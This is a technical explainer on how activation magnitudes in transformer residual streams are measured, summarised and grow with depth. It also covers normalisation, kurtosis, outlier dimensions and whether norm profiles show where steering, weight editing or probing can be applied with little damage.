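# Activation magnitudes across transformer layers and whether they show where it is safe to intervene

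## The residual stream, normalisation and three kinds of intervention

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These numbers are the model's activations, and "activation magnitude" loosely means how large they are. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before the model predicts the next token. In most current models, the vectors' norm (their overall size) grows from layer to layer, and a few tokens have individual values that are orders of magnitude larger than is typical.

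Someone who wants a model to decline dangerous requests more often, or to stop repeating an outdated fact, can alter its activations while it runs or alter the weights that produce them. Either way, they have to choose a layer. Activation magnitudes are easy to measure, so they would be a convenient guide if they showed which layers can be changed with little damage.

### A running sum

Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens: for each token it computes a weighted mix of vectors derived from that token and the ones before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on one token at a time, multiplying its vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying by another matrix. Neither sublayer replaces the token's vector. The model adds each output to what is already there. Csordás, Manning and Potts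 (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write this out for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. With $h_l$ for the vector that enters layer $l$, and $N$ for a normalisation step explained below,

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(N(h_l)), \qquad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(N(h_l + a_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l .$$

The starting vector $h_0$ is the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. After $L$ layers, the vector is $h_0$ plus every attention and MLP output from those layers.

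*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Sublayers "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding their output. Whatever enters the sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and the paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. So a vector added at layer 10 is still part of the input to every later layer, which is a large part of why such interventions work.

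Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out to keep the algebra simple, reasoning that it is a linear operation up to a variable scaling. That is fine for most of their purposes, but the variable scaling is central to any analysis of magnitudes.

### What normalisation removes

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the version known as LayerNorm. It takes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ over the $d$ numbers of a single vector $x$ and computes

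$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta .$$

The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are vectors that the model learns in training, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little and dropped it. In its usual present form their RMSNorm is

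$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2} .$$

In the tests reported in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7% to 64%. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

The root mean square (RMS) of a vector is its norm (Euclidean length) divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Multiplying $x$ by ten also multiplies its RMS by ten, so the factor cancels and the output stays the same. The output therefore depends on the direction of $x$ but not on its length. LayerNorm has the same property, apart from the negligible effect of $\epsilon$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that LayerNorm places every vector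 on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ before applying the gain and the bias. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that the gain stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid.

Where a layer applies normalisation also matters. The original transformer of 2017 used a post-norm design, which normalises the residual stream itself after each addition, computing $N(x + F(x))$ for a sublayer $F$. A pre-norm model computes $x + F(N(x))$. It normalises only the copy that goes into the sublayer, leaves the running sum alone, and normalises once more just before the prediction. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains why pre-norm models are easier to train. In a post-norm model at the start of training, the expected gradients near the output are large, so engineers have to begin with very small learning rates and raise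 them slowly. When Xiong and colleagues skipped this warm-up, a post-norm translation model reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of only 8.45, against about 34 with it. Pre-norm models trained well without a warm-up. They are now the usual choice, as *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) notes, but nothing resets their running sum, so it can keep growing.

### The same vector added to a short and a long stream

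The length of the residual stream matters even though every sublayer receives a normalised copy, as an example with $d = 4$ shows. Let a token's residual stream be $h = (5, -1, -3, -1)$, and suppose an intervention adds $v = (1, -5, 3, 1)$. Both vectors have norm 6, and $v$ is orthogonal to $h$. The coordinates of each vector sum to zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same result if the gain is 1 and the bias is 0.

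| Residual stream | Norm | Input to the next sublayer | Angle to $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h = (5, -1, -3, -1)$ | 6 | (1.67, −0.33, −1.00, −0.33) | 0° |
| $10h = (50, -10, -30, -10)$ | 60 | (1.67, −0.33, −1.00, −0.33) | 0° |
| $h + v = (6, -6, 0, 0)$ | 8.5 | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) | 45° |
| $10h + v = (51, -15, -27, -9)$ | 60.3 | (1.69, −0.50, −0.90, −0.30) | 5.7° |

Without $v$, the next sublayer gets the same input from $h$ and $10h$. Adding $v$ changes that input a lot for $h$ but only slightly for $10h$, because the model normalises after the addition. It divides $v$ by the RMS of the whole sum, which is about 4 for $h + v$ and about 30 for $10h + v$.

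For a small $v$ there is a general rule. The derivative that Zhang and Sennrich give for their normaliser implies

$$N(h + v) - N(h) \approx \frac{v_\perp}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)},$$

where $v_\perp$ is the part of $v$ at right angles to $h$ (leaving the gain aside). The part of $v$ that points along $h$ only makes the stream longer or shorter, and the next normalisation takes that away again.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes magnitude in pre-norm models as having little effect on the forward pass, because the computation depends far more on direction than on scale. Magnitude does matter in the backward pass during training, because the normalisation multiplies gradients by a factor of order $1/\mathrm{RMS}$, which shrinks them. The same factor applies to a vector added from outside, since a gradient measures how much the output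 responds to a small change in the input. A vector of fixed length therefore has less effect where activations are larger.

The same applies to the outputs of the model's own sublayers. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that two streams with the same direction but different lengths produce similar sublayer outputs, and that the same output barely moves the long stream but can rotate the short one. They also claim that this wastes much of a deep model's capacity. That claim deserves some caution because they work at the company Zyphra and are arguing for their own architecture, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. They also observe that stream length varies between tokens within a layer, so an intervention that adds one vector at every token will rotate some tokens' streams much further than others.

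Some current models depart from the plain pre-norm running sum by also normalising each sublayer's output before adding it, which *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists among the ways to contain growth of the stream. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 departs further by using Attention Residuals. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that these form each hidden state as a learned weighted combination of earlier sublayer outputs, whereas an ordinary model gives every earlier output a weight of one. An added vector may not carry forward at full strength in such a model, so the calculations above would have to be redone.

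### Steering, weight editing and probing

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v .$$

The steering vector $v$ sets the direction and the steering coefficient $\alpha$ the strength. A common recipe for $v$ is the difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used it for twelve concepts, among them joy, evil and sycophancy. To get a vector for joy, they instructed a model to write joyfully and sampled 500 responses. For contrast they took another 500 that either expressed the opposite or came from an empty prompt. They ran both sets through the model they wanted to steer, recorded the residual stream at one layer, averaged it over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in each set, and subtracted:

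$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_- .$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v$ at that layer makes the output more joyful, up to a point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the next-token scores come to depend only on the direction of $v$ and no longer on the prompt. This happens because pre-norm design gives every later sublayer input of fixed scale, which bounds its output, as *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) shows for pre-norm blocks in general. The term $\alpha v$ keeps growing and eventually dominates the sum. With a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens under the joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

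A steering vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features.

Weight editing changes the model's parameters, so the effect lasts until someone reverses it. Suppose an editor wants a model to continue "The Eiffel Tower stands in" with "Rome". Ferrando and colleagues explain that an MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors stored in the weights, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. If the editor finds a neuron that is active on mentions of the tower and changes its stored vector by $\delta$, the edit adds $n\delta$ to the residual stream of every token that activates the neuron with strength $n$. The amount added therefore depends on the input, whereas basic steering adds the same vector whatever the text.

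Normalisation offers no protection against an edit that is too large. Ba and colleagues remark that a model which normalises only the input to its weights, as pre-norm transformers do, is not invariant to a rescaling of those weights: if an editor doubles the matrix that writes to the stream, what it writes doubles too. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) supplies a matching measure of size for a weight matrix $W$, namely the largest ratio of output RMS to input RMS,

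$$\|W\|_{\mathrm{RMS}\to\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{d_{\mathrm{in}}}{d_{\mathrm{out}}}}\;\|W\|_2 ,$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the greatest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Applied to the change in a matrix, this caps how much the edit can alter the matrix's output for an input of RMS 1. How far the alteration then turns the residual stream depends on how long the stream is at that layer.

Probing doesn't change the model, so it is an intervention only in a loose sense. A probe is a small classifier trained on recorded activations. To test whether a layer carries information about truth, for example, a researcher might record the residual stream for a thousand true and a thousand false statements, fit a weight vector $w$ and a threshold $b$, and check whether the sign of $w \cdot h + b$ sorts new statements correctly. People use probes to choose the layer and direction for an intervention,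 but the lengths of the activation vectors can mislead them. In the four-number example, a probe with $w = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $b = -20$ scores $h$ at −15 and $10h$ at +30. It puts them in opposite classes, although the next sublayer would receive exactly the same input from both. Normalising the activations first avoids this.

### The question of safe layers

The most common measure of how much an intervention damages a model is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token in a sample of text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, called cross-entropy, on a million tokens of web text. A rise of 0.1 in cross-entropy means perplexity is about 10% higher. Perplexity can detect garbled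 output, but an intervention can make a model worse at arithmetic even if it still writes fluently, so researchers also run benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

A model's norm profile is the typical norm of its residual stream at each layer. The question is whether this profile shows where someone can intervene without harming the output or the abilities they did not mean to touch. "Safe" here means only that the intervention avoids this harm, so an intervention at a safe layer can still make the model more dangerous.

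In the four-number example, adding $v$ to the long stream caused little disturbance but also had little effect. Adding $10v$ to $10h$ turns the stream by 45 degrees, just as in the short case. A large norm might therefore mark a layer that tolerates intervention well, or only a layer where the same vector is weaker relative to the stream. Only experiments that compare layers at equal relative strength, and measure both the intended effect and the damage, can distinguish these possibilities.

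## What is measured as activation magnitude, and how it is summarised

Comparing layers at equal relative intervention strength requires a reliable measure of the residual stream's norm at each layer. But researchers use "activation magnitude" for several different quantities, and the ranking of layers can depend on which one is used.

### Five quantities with one name

For a vector $h$ of width $d$, the first two are the norm, $\|h\|$, and the RMS, $\|h\|/\sqrt d$. The next two are the standard deviation and the largest absolute value. If the coordinates have mean $\mu$, these are

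$$\mathrm{SD}(h) = \sqrt{\mathrm{RMS}(h)^2 - \mu^2}, \qquad \max_i |h_i| .$$

The fifth is the norm of what one sublayer writes, $\|a_l\|$ or $\|m_l\|$. Suppose a token's residual stream took these values at three layers:

| Layer | Vector | Norm | RMS | SD | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | (3, −3, 3, −3) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | (5, −1, −3, −1) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

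Layer A has the largest norm and the smallest standard deviation, and layer C has the largest single value.

Within one model, the norm and the RMS always rank layers the same way, because $d$ is the same at every layer. They may rank layers from different models differently, since coordinates of typical size 1 give a norm of 32 at width 1,024 but 64 at width 4,096. The standard deviation equals the RMS if the coordinates average zero, and in real models the difference is usually small. Even a vector of width 4,096 with one coordinate at 3,000 and zeros elsewhere has a mean of only 0.7, against an RMS of 47. The largest absolute value can lie anywhere between the RMS and the norm, and it can jump at a layer where the rest of the vector hardly changes.

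A sublayer's output norm measures the size of the vector it adds to the residual stream, which doesn't by itself determine the stream's norm after the addition. If the stream has norm 100 and a sublayer adds a vector of norm 30, the new norm can be anywhere from 70 to 130, depending on the angle between the two vectors. Output norms can therefore rise across layers while the stream's norm stays flat.

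The absolute level of a profile means little in a pre-norm model. Multiplying the embeddings and all the weights and biases that write to the stream by ten would raise every norm tenfold, but normalisation would remove the factor and the predictions would stay the same. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models do arithmetic, found norms 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in the older models GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama, at each of the five layers it examined. Width can't explain this, since a factor of 20 would require a stream 400 times as wide. The gap shows only that a vector added to GPT-J must be longer to have the same effect, not that the model tolerates intervention better. Ratios between layers of the same model are more informative. Over the same five layers, the mean norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama.

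### A measuring procedure

1. Pick the recording point. In the notation used earlier, the choices are $h_l$ (before attention), $h_l + a_l$ (between the sublayers) and $h_{l+1}$ (after the block). The stream after one block is also the stream before the next block's attention, so two correct profiles can differ by one in their layer numbers. GPT-J and Pythia run attention and the MLP in parallel and have no point in between, which makes the end of the block the safest choice for comparing models. Some software applies the model's final normalisation before returning the last layer, and a profile made that way drops abruptly at the end.

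2. Record the raw stream. The normalised copy is useless for a norm profile, though it may serve other purposes just as well. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained probes for grammatical structure on both versions. The best scores, for the share of grammatical links recovered, were 0.7755 on raw and 0.7741 on normalised activations. The gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest recording points, where raw norms grew sharply.

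3. Pick the text. It should resemble the text on which the intervention will run, and every layer should get the same tokens. Decide whether to measure all positions or only the last token of each prompt, because the two can give different answers.

4. Compute in 32-bit precision, even if the model runs in 16-bit. The float16 format can't hold numbers above 65,504, so squaring a coordinate of 256 already overflows. The bfloat16 format has the range but spaces its numbers 16 apart around 3,000, and adding 5 to a coordinate of that size changes nothing.

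5. Remove padding, the filler that makes prompts in a batch equally long. If the software pads on the left, position 0 holds filler, and a script that drops position 0 to get rid of the first real token will miss it.

6. Treat the first token separately. Many models begin every text with a special start token, often abbreviated BOS, whose norm is far out of line with the rest.

7. Take one norm per token and layer, and report the median over tokens with a measure of spread.

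8. Plot the medians on a logarithmic axis, where steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. The growth rate per layer between layers $j$ and $k$ is $g = (n_k/n_j)^{1/(k-j)}$, where $n$ is the median norm. A rise from 10 at layer 5 to 40 at layer 25 gives $g \approx 1.07$, or 7% a layer. Two endpoints can mislead if the curve bends between them, so it's better to fit a line to the logarithms and say which layers it covers.

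The sixth step can determine the result. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tracked the norm of the start token through Llama-3.2-3B. It was 20 at layer 0 and 594 at layer 5, and it stayed within about one unit of 594 through layer 20. This was about 14 times the norm of a typical later token at the same layer, which puts the typical norm near 42. An average that includes the start token therefore depends on prompt length. It would be about 98 for a ten-token prompt and about 48 for a hundred-token prompt. Using more prompts doesn't remove this effect, because the start token can't attend to later tokens, and its norm was identical in all eight prompts tested.

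*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) shows how much the way activations are summarised can affect a conclusion. It uses the similarity of activations across layers to estimate how much of a model's depth does distinct work, and compares the result with a reference value. Llama-3.1-8B was 24% below the reference with the start token included and 41% below without it. Gemma-3-12b was the only model above the reference, by 17%, but it also fell below when every token's activation vector was scaled to the same length before averaging.

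The first token's spike isn't a fixed property of transformers either. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-2 models with versions that had LayerNorm removed. The first token's norm jumped from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3 in the ordinary models, but stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout the versions without LayerNorm. Anyone measuring activations should therefore check the first token's norm before deciding how to handle it.

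### Mean, median and spread

Suppose 100 tokens have norm 50 at some layer and one token has norm 3,000. The mean is

$$\frac{100 \times 50 + 3000}{101} \approx 79,$$

although no token has a norm anywhere near 79. The median is 50. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 52. Pooling all the tokens' coordinates into one root mean square, and converting that back to a norm, gives 303. All four figures are correct summaries of the same data. If the long token reached 3,000 only at middle layers, the profile of means would show a hump there, and someone looking for a special zone in the network might take it for one.

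Real distributions can be more lopsided than this. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the norms of 20,480 tokens in small looped models, which pass the stream through the same layers several times. In one 44-million-parameter version, the mean norm was 63,347 and the median 2,986, because a small minority of tokens had norms above 100,000. These were experimental models with a training problem, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary ones, but they show why a table should give the median and a high percentile along with any mean.

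The usual measure of spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. In the example it is 369%, and without the one long token it would be zero. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measures it because the paper's steering method treats the activations at a layer as points on a sphere, which requires them to be about equally long. The paper combines the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect answers to make 5,918 texts, and records the norm of each text's last token at every layer. The ranges below run from the layer with the least spread to the layer with the most.

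| Model | Layers | Coefficient of variation, layers 0–2 | Layer 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 7.2–13.4% | 1.7–8.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 8.4–12.3% | 3.5–8.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 32 | 10.8–16.5% | 2.1–8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 2.1–4.3% | 1.8–3.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 8.8–11.5% | 5.4–12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 1.6–2.9% | 2.2–14.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 6.1–8.4% | 0.5–7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 2.4–2.9% | 1.7–4.4% |

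From layer 3 onwards, the spread is at most 8.5% in the first four models, which Dalili and colleagues steered, and at most 14.6% across all eight. One typical norm per layer therefore describes last-token activations fairly well, and adding a vector of fixed length would turn most of them by a similar angle. The spread is not always smaller in later layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, it is widest after layer 2.

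The table draws on one token per text, always from the same position, and all the texts were short questions with answers, so it doesn't show that all tokens at a layer have similar norms. Such a sample would never include the start token, whose norm in Llama-3.2-3B is 14 times the typical one. The numbers are more reliable for someone who steers only the last token than for someone who adds a vector at every position.

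### Kurtosis as a test for outlying coordinates

A long vector may have all its coordinates somewhat enlarged or a single one enlarged enormously. The norm can't separate these cases, but kurtosis can. For one token's vector it is

$$\kappa(h) = \frac{\frac1d \sum_i (h_i - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d \sum_i (h_i - \mu)^2\right)^2} .$$

Kurtosis gives extreme coordinates a very large weight because it uses the fourth power. Numbers drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3. In a vector of 1,280 such numbers with standard deviation 1, setting one number to 20 raises the norm by about 15%, from 36 to 41, and the kurtosis from 3 to about 74. Multiplying the whole vector by a constant leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so kurtosis carries no information about the vector's length.

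*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) uses kurtosis to test whether some coordinates of the residual stream are special. In theory none should be, because sublayers read and write the stream through full matrices, so one could rotate its coordinate axes, adjust the matrices to match, and have the same model. Each feature would then point in a random direction. In many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction look normally distributed, and so would those of a sum of such features. A kurtosis well above 3, the value for a normal distribution, therefore means that something has favoured particular coordinates. A kurtosis near 3 doesn't rule this out, since favoured coordinates could happen to have normally distributed values.

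The three researchers, all at Anthropic, applied the test to a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point, and the kurtosis was far above 3. When they applied a random rotation to the recorded vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, as the theory predicts. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all coordinates alike didn't remove the outliers. They then trained a model in which every read from the stream and every write to it went through its own random rotation. This model performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis in its stream was almost exactly 3. They had now excluded normalisation and, less completely, rounding error. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, of causing the outliers because it rescales the update to each parameter separately, but they did not claim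 to have proved it.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the suspicion by training small GPT-2 models with different algorithms. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with a relative of Adam, and 3.2 with plain gradient descent, which learned much more slowly. OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that computes its updates in rotated coordinates, gave a kurtosis of 3.0 at about the same perplexity as Adam. But that result also depended on changes to normalisation and attention. With standard LayerNorm restored, kurtosis under OrthoAdam was 188. Adam therefore looks like a major cause of high kurtosis, but not a sufficient explanation for it.

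Results from larger models have since confirmed that a model can perform well without high kurtosis. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model had an average kurtosis of over 600 across its layers, while a model with a redesigned block stayed under 10 and matched its training loss. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, report a kurtosis of 0.04 with their training recipe, compared with 1,818.56 for standard models.

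These figures aren't all on the same scale. Park and colleagues report excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3, so their 0.04 corresponds to 3.04 by the formula above. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) uses a definition that doesn't subtract the mean. Kurtosis can also be higher in wider models, because a vector dominated by one coordinate has a kurtosis close to $d$. It varies with token position too. In the 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 that Kaul and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, the average was 1,657 for the first token and 352 for the others.

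### Outlier dimensions and cosine similarity

Kurtosis shows that outlying coordinates exist, but doesn't identify them or show whether they recur across texts. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates that are extreme on most inputs, which they call outlier dimensions. They ran 50,000 text fragments through eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and ranked all absolute activation values in each layer. A coordinate counted as an outlier dimension if its median value fell in the top 1%. The last layers had 4 to 38 outlier dimensions out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates, and most of these were not outliers in earlier layers. Outlier dimensions differ from massive activations, which appear at only a few tokens and mostly in middle layers.

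In most of the models, the outlier dimensions raise the scores of frequent words such as "the". Setting these dimensions to zero cut next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B, whereas zeroing as many random dimensions never lowered it by more than 0.1%. In OPT-13B, however, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.5%. OPT's outlier dimensions were nevertheless the most extreme, averaging 29 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 9 in Qwen. The size of a dimension's activations was therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell when it was removed.

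A few large coordinates can also take over cosine similarity, the standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} .$$

Suppose $u$ and $v$ share one coordinate of size $C$, and their remaining parts are perpendicular and each have length $R$. Then $\cos(u,v) = C^2/(C^2+R^2)$. With $R = 50$ and $C = 150$, the similarity is 0.9, although the vectors share nothing outside that one coordinate. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses the limiting case, a similarity of 1, to explain why unusual tokens from unrelated images look almost identical.

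Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed how common this was in the language models of the time. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they could calculate each coordinate's share of the average similarity between random pairs of words. In two late layers of XLNet, one of 768 coordinates accounted for more than 99% of that average. When they removed three coordinates from the final layer of GPT-2, the new similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones.

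In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate averaged 180, while the other 767 had a standard deviation of 0.77. Those 767 coordinates together contribute a length of about 21, so the dominant coordinate accounts for almost all of the norm of roughly 181. A norm profile of such a layer therefore mostly reflects the size of that one coordinate.

Timkey and van Schijndel also set coordinates to zero and found that, in GPT-2 and XLNet, the ones that dominated similarity had hardly any influence on the predictions. This is closer to the later result for OPT than to the one for Qwen. To correct for this dominance, they recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities then matched human ratings of word meaning better in nearly every layer, and the last layers no longer seemed to lose information about meaning.

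Newer models still have the problem. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used cosine similarity to compare how twelve models arrange emotions. In the base version of Gemma-3 1B, nearly all vectors point in similar directions, and its arrangement correlated with those of the other eleven at only 0.17 to 0.25. The paper treats this as a measurement error. That's plausible, but the model could also really arrange emotions differently.

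The Euclidean norm has the same weakness, because squaring lets a few large coordinates dominate the total. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) notes this for Euclidean distance. The full norm is still the right one for calculating how far an added vector turns the residual stream, because the model's normaliser includes those coordinates in the RMS it divides by. A second profile without the outlier dimensions would show whether growth with depth is general or confined to a few coordinates.

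### What to publish with a norm profile

A reader can compare two profiles only if both come with enough detail to repeat the measurement. A sufficient caption might read: "The curve shows the median over tokens of the Euclidean norm of the residual stream after each block, before the final normalisation, with the 5th and 95th percentiles, on a logarithmic axis. The model is the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, run in bfloat16 with norms computed in float32. The text is 500 passages of 256 tokens from Wikipedia. All positions are included except padding and the start token, which is plotted separately."

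When a plot compares models, the caption should also state each model's width and number of layers, and whether it normalises sublayer outputs before adding them. The horizontal axis should show relative depth (the layer index divided by the number of layers), and each curve should be divided by its value at a stated layer, since the absolute level is arbitrary. If the profile is meant to guide an intervention, its tokens should come from the positions where the intervention will act.

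## How the norm of the residual stream grows with depth

In most pre-norm models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. Ferrando and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Turner (2023) with observing that this growth is exponential, meaning that the norm rises by roughly the same percentage at every layer. Many later papers also call the growth exponential. This description is fairly accurate for the model that Heimersheim and Turner studied most closely, but less accurate for newer models.

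### The 2023 measurements

Turner noticed that the norm of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Heimersheim had already seen something similar in GPT-2 small, which has 12. For GPT-2 XL, they had GPT-4 write dozens of strings that could have come from GPT-2's training text, and added a few of their own. They ran these through the model, recorded the norm of every token's residual stream at every layer, and averaged the norms at each layer, excluding the first position. On a logarithmic axis, the averages formed nearly a straight line from layer 5 to layer 41. The norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, or a factor of 4.9 over those 36 layers.

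They then measured other open models, including the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. Most had long stretches of exponential growth. The smallest models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 small, grew faster than exponentially, so their percentage growth per layer increased with depth. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the stream rose from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the last, an average of 21% a layer. This roughly eightfold rise was close to that of GPT-2 XL, whose norm went from around 30 to just over 200. The small model therefore seems to have grown faster per layer because it had fewer layers in which to grow by a similar factor.

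In some models from EleutherAI, the group behind GPT-Neo and Pythia, the norm fell towards the end instead of growing. This surprised Heimersheim and Turner, who expected layers to have trouble removing anything from the stream. A reader of their study pointed out that all the falls came in the last two layers and suspected they had to do with preparing the output, since Pythia divides text into tokens differently from OPT. Heimersheim and Turner didn't test this explanation in the study.

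The other exception was the first token. In GPT-2 XL its norm rose steeply in the early layers, stayed far above those of other tokens, and fell again near the end. Heimersheim and Turner propose that a model can learn the exact size of the first token's activations and cancel part of them, because they are the same in every text. This would explain how the norm can fall, but not why it first rises so steeply.

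### What the squared norm of a sum implies

Some algebra shows which kinds of update produce which kinds of growth. Let $u_l = a_l + m_l$ be everything that layer $l$ adds, and $\theta_l$ the angle between this update and the stream. Then

$$\|h_{l+1}\|^2 = \|h_l\|^2 + \|u_l\|^2 + 2\,\|h_l\|\,\|u_l\|\cos\theta_l .$$

Suppose first that the updates are independent and all have norm $u$. Independent random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the last term is close to zero and

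$$\|h_L\| \approx \sqrt{\|h_0\|^2 + L u^2} .$$

The norm then grows with the square root of depth. If the stream starts at norm 1 and each layer's update has norm 1, the norm is 5 after 24 layers and 7 after 48, so the first 24 layers add 4 and the next 24 add only 2.

Untrained networks follow this formula closely. *Transforming Rank* (2026) reports the RMS of the stream in 384-layer networks at initialisation. When normalisation gave every update an RMS of 1, the stream reached about 19.7, and the formula gives 19.6. An ordinary pre-norm network reached about 14.5 because its updates were smaller.

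Now suppose that each update is a fixed fraction $r$ of the current norm, at a fixed angle. Dividing the first equation by $\|h_l\|^2$ gives the growth factor

$$g = \frac{\|h_{l+1}\|}{\|h_l\|} = \sqrt{1 + r^2 + 2r\cos\theta} .$$

The norm of the residual stream grows by the same factor $g$ at every layer, so growth is exponential. If each update is perpendicular to the stream and has $r = 0.3$ times its norm, then $g = 1.044$, which is nearly the rate in GPT-2 XL.

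An update that points in the same direction as the residual stream adds its full length to the stream's norm. The table shows the norm after 48 layers for a stream that starts with norm 1.

| Size of each update | Perpendicular to the stream | Aligned with the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Norm 1 at every layer | 7 | 49 |
| 30% of the current norm | 7.9 | about 290,000 |

Even slight alignment makes the norm much larger over many layers. With $r = 0.3$ and a cosine of 0.1, the norm after 48 layers is 29, compared with 7.9 for a cosine of 0. The norm falls only if the cosine is below $-r/2$, which for $r = 0.3$ means an angle of more than about 99 degrees.

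Growth of 4.5% a layer is therefore compatible with very different updates. They could be perpendicular to the stream and 30% as long, or aligned with it and only 4.5% as long. Heimersheim and Turner compared the outputs of GPT-2 XL's sublayers with the actual growth and found that the norm grew much faster than perpendicular updates would produce, but much more slowly than fully aligned ones would, so the model's updates must point partly along the stream.

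Other work also contradicts the assumption of independent updates. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* found correlated updates across layers in sixteen models, but its similarity measure ignores rotations, so it doesn't give the angle in the formula. *Loop-μP* (2026) shows alignment more clearly. In looped transformers trained with eight passes through the same layers, the updates from any two passes had positive cosine similarity, except when one of them was the last pass. Figliolia and Millidge expect alignment early in the training of ordinary models too, because layer outputs then point in roughly the same direction as the token's embedding. Such alignment can make the norm grow about linearly with the number of layers.

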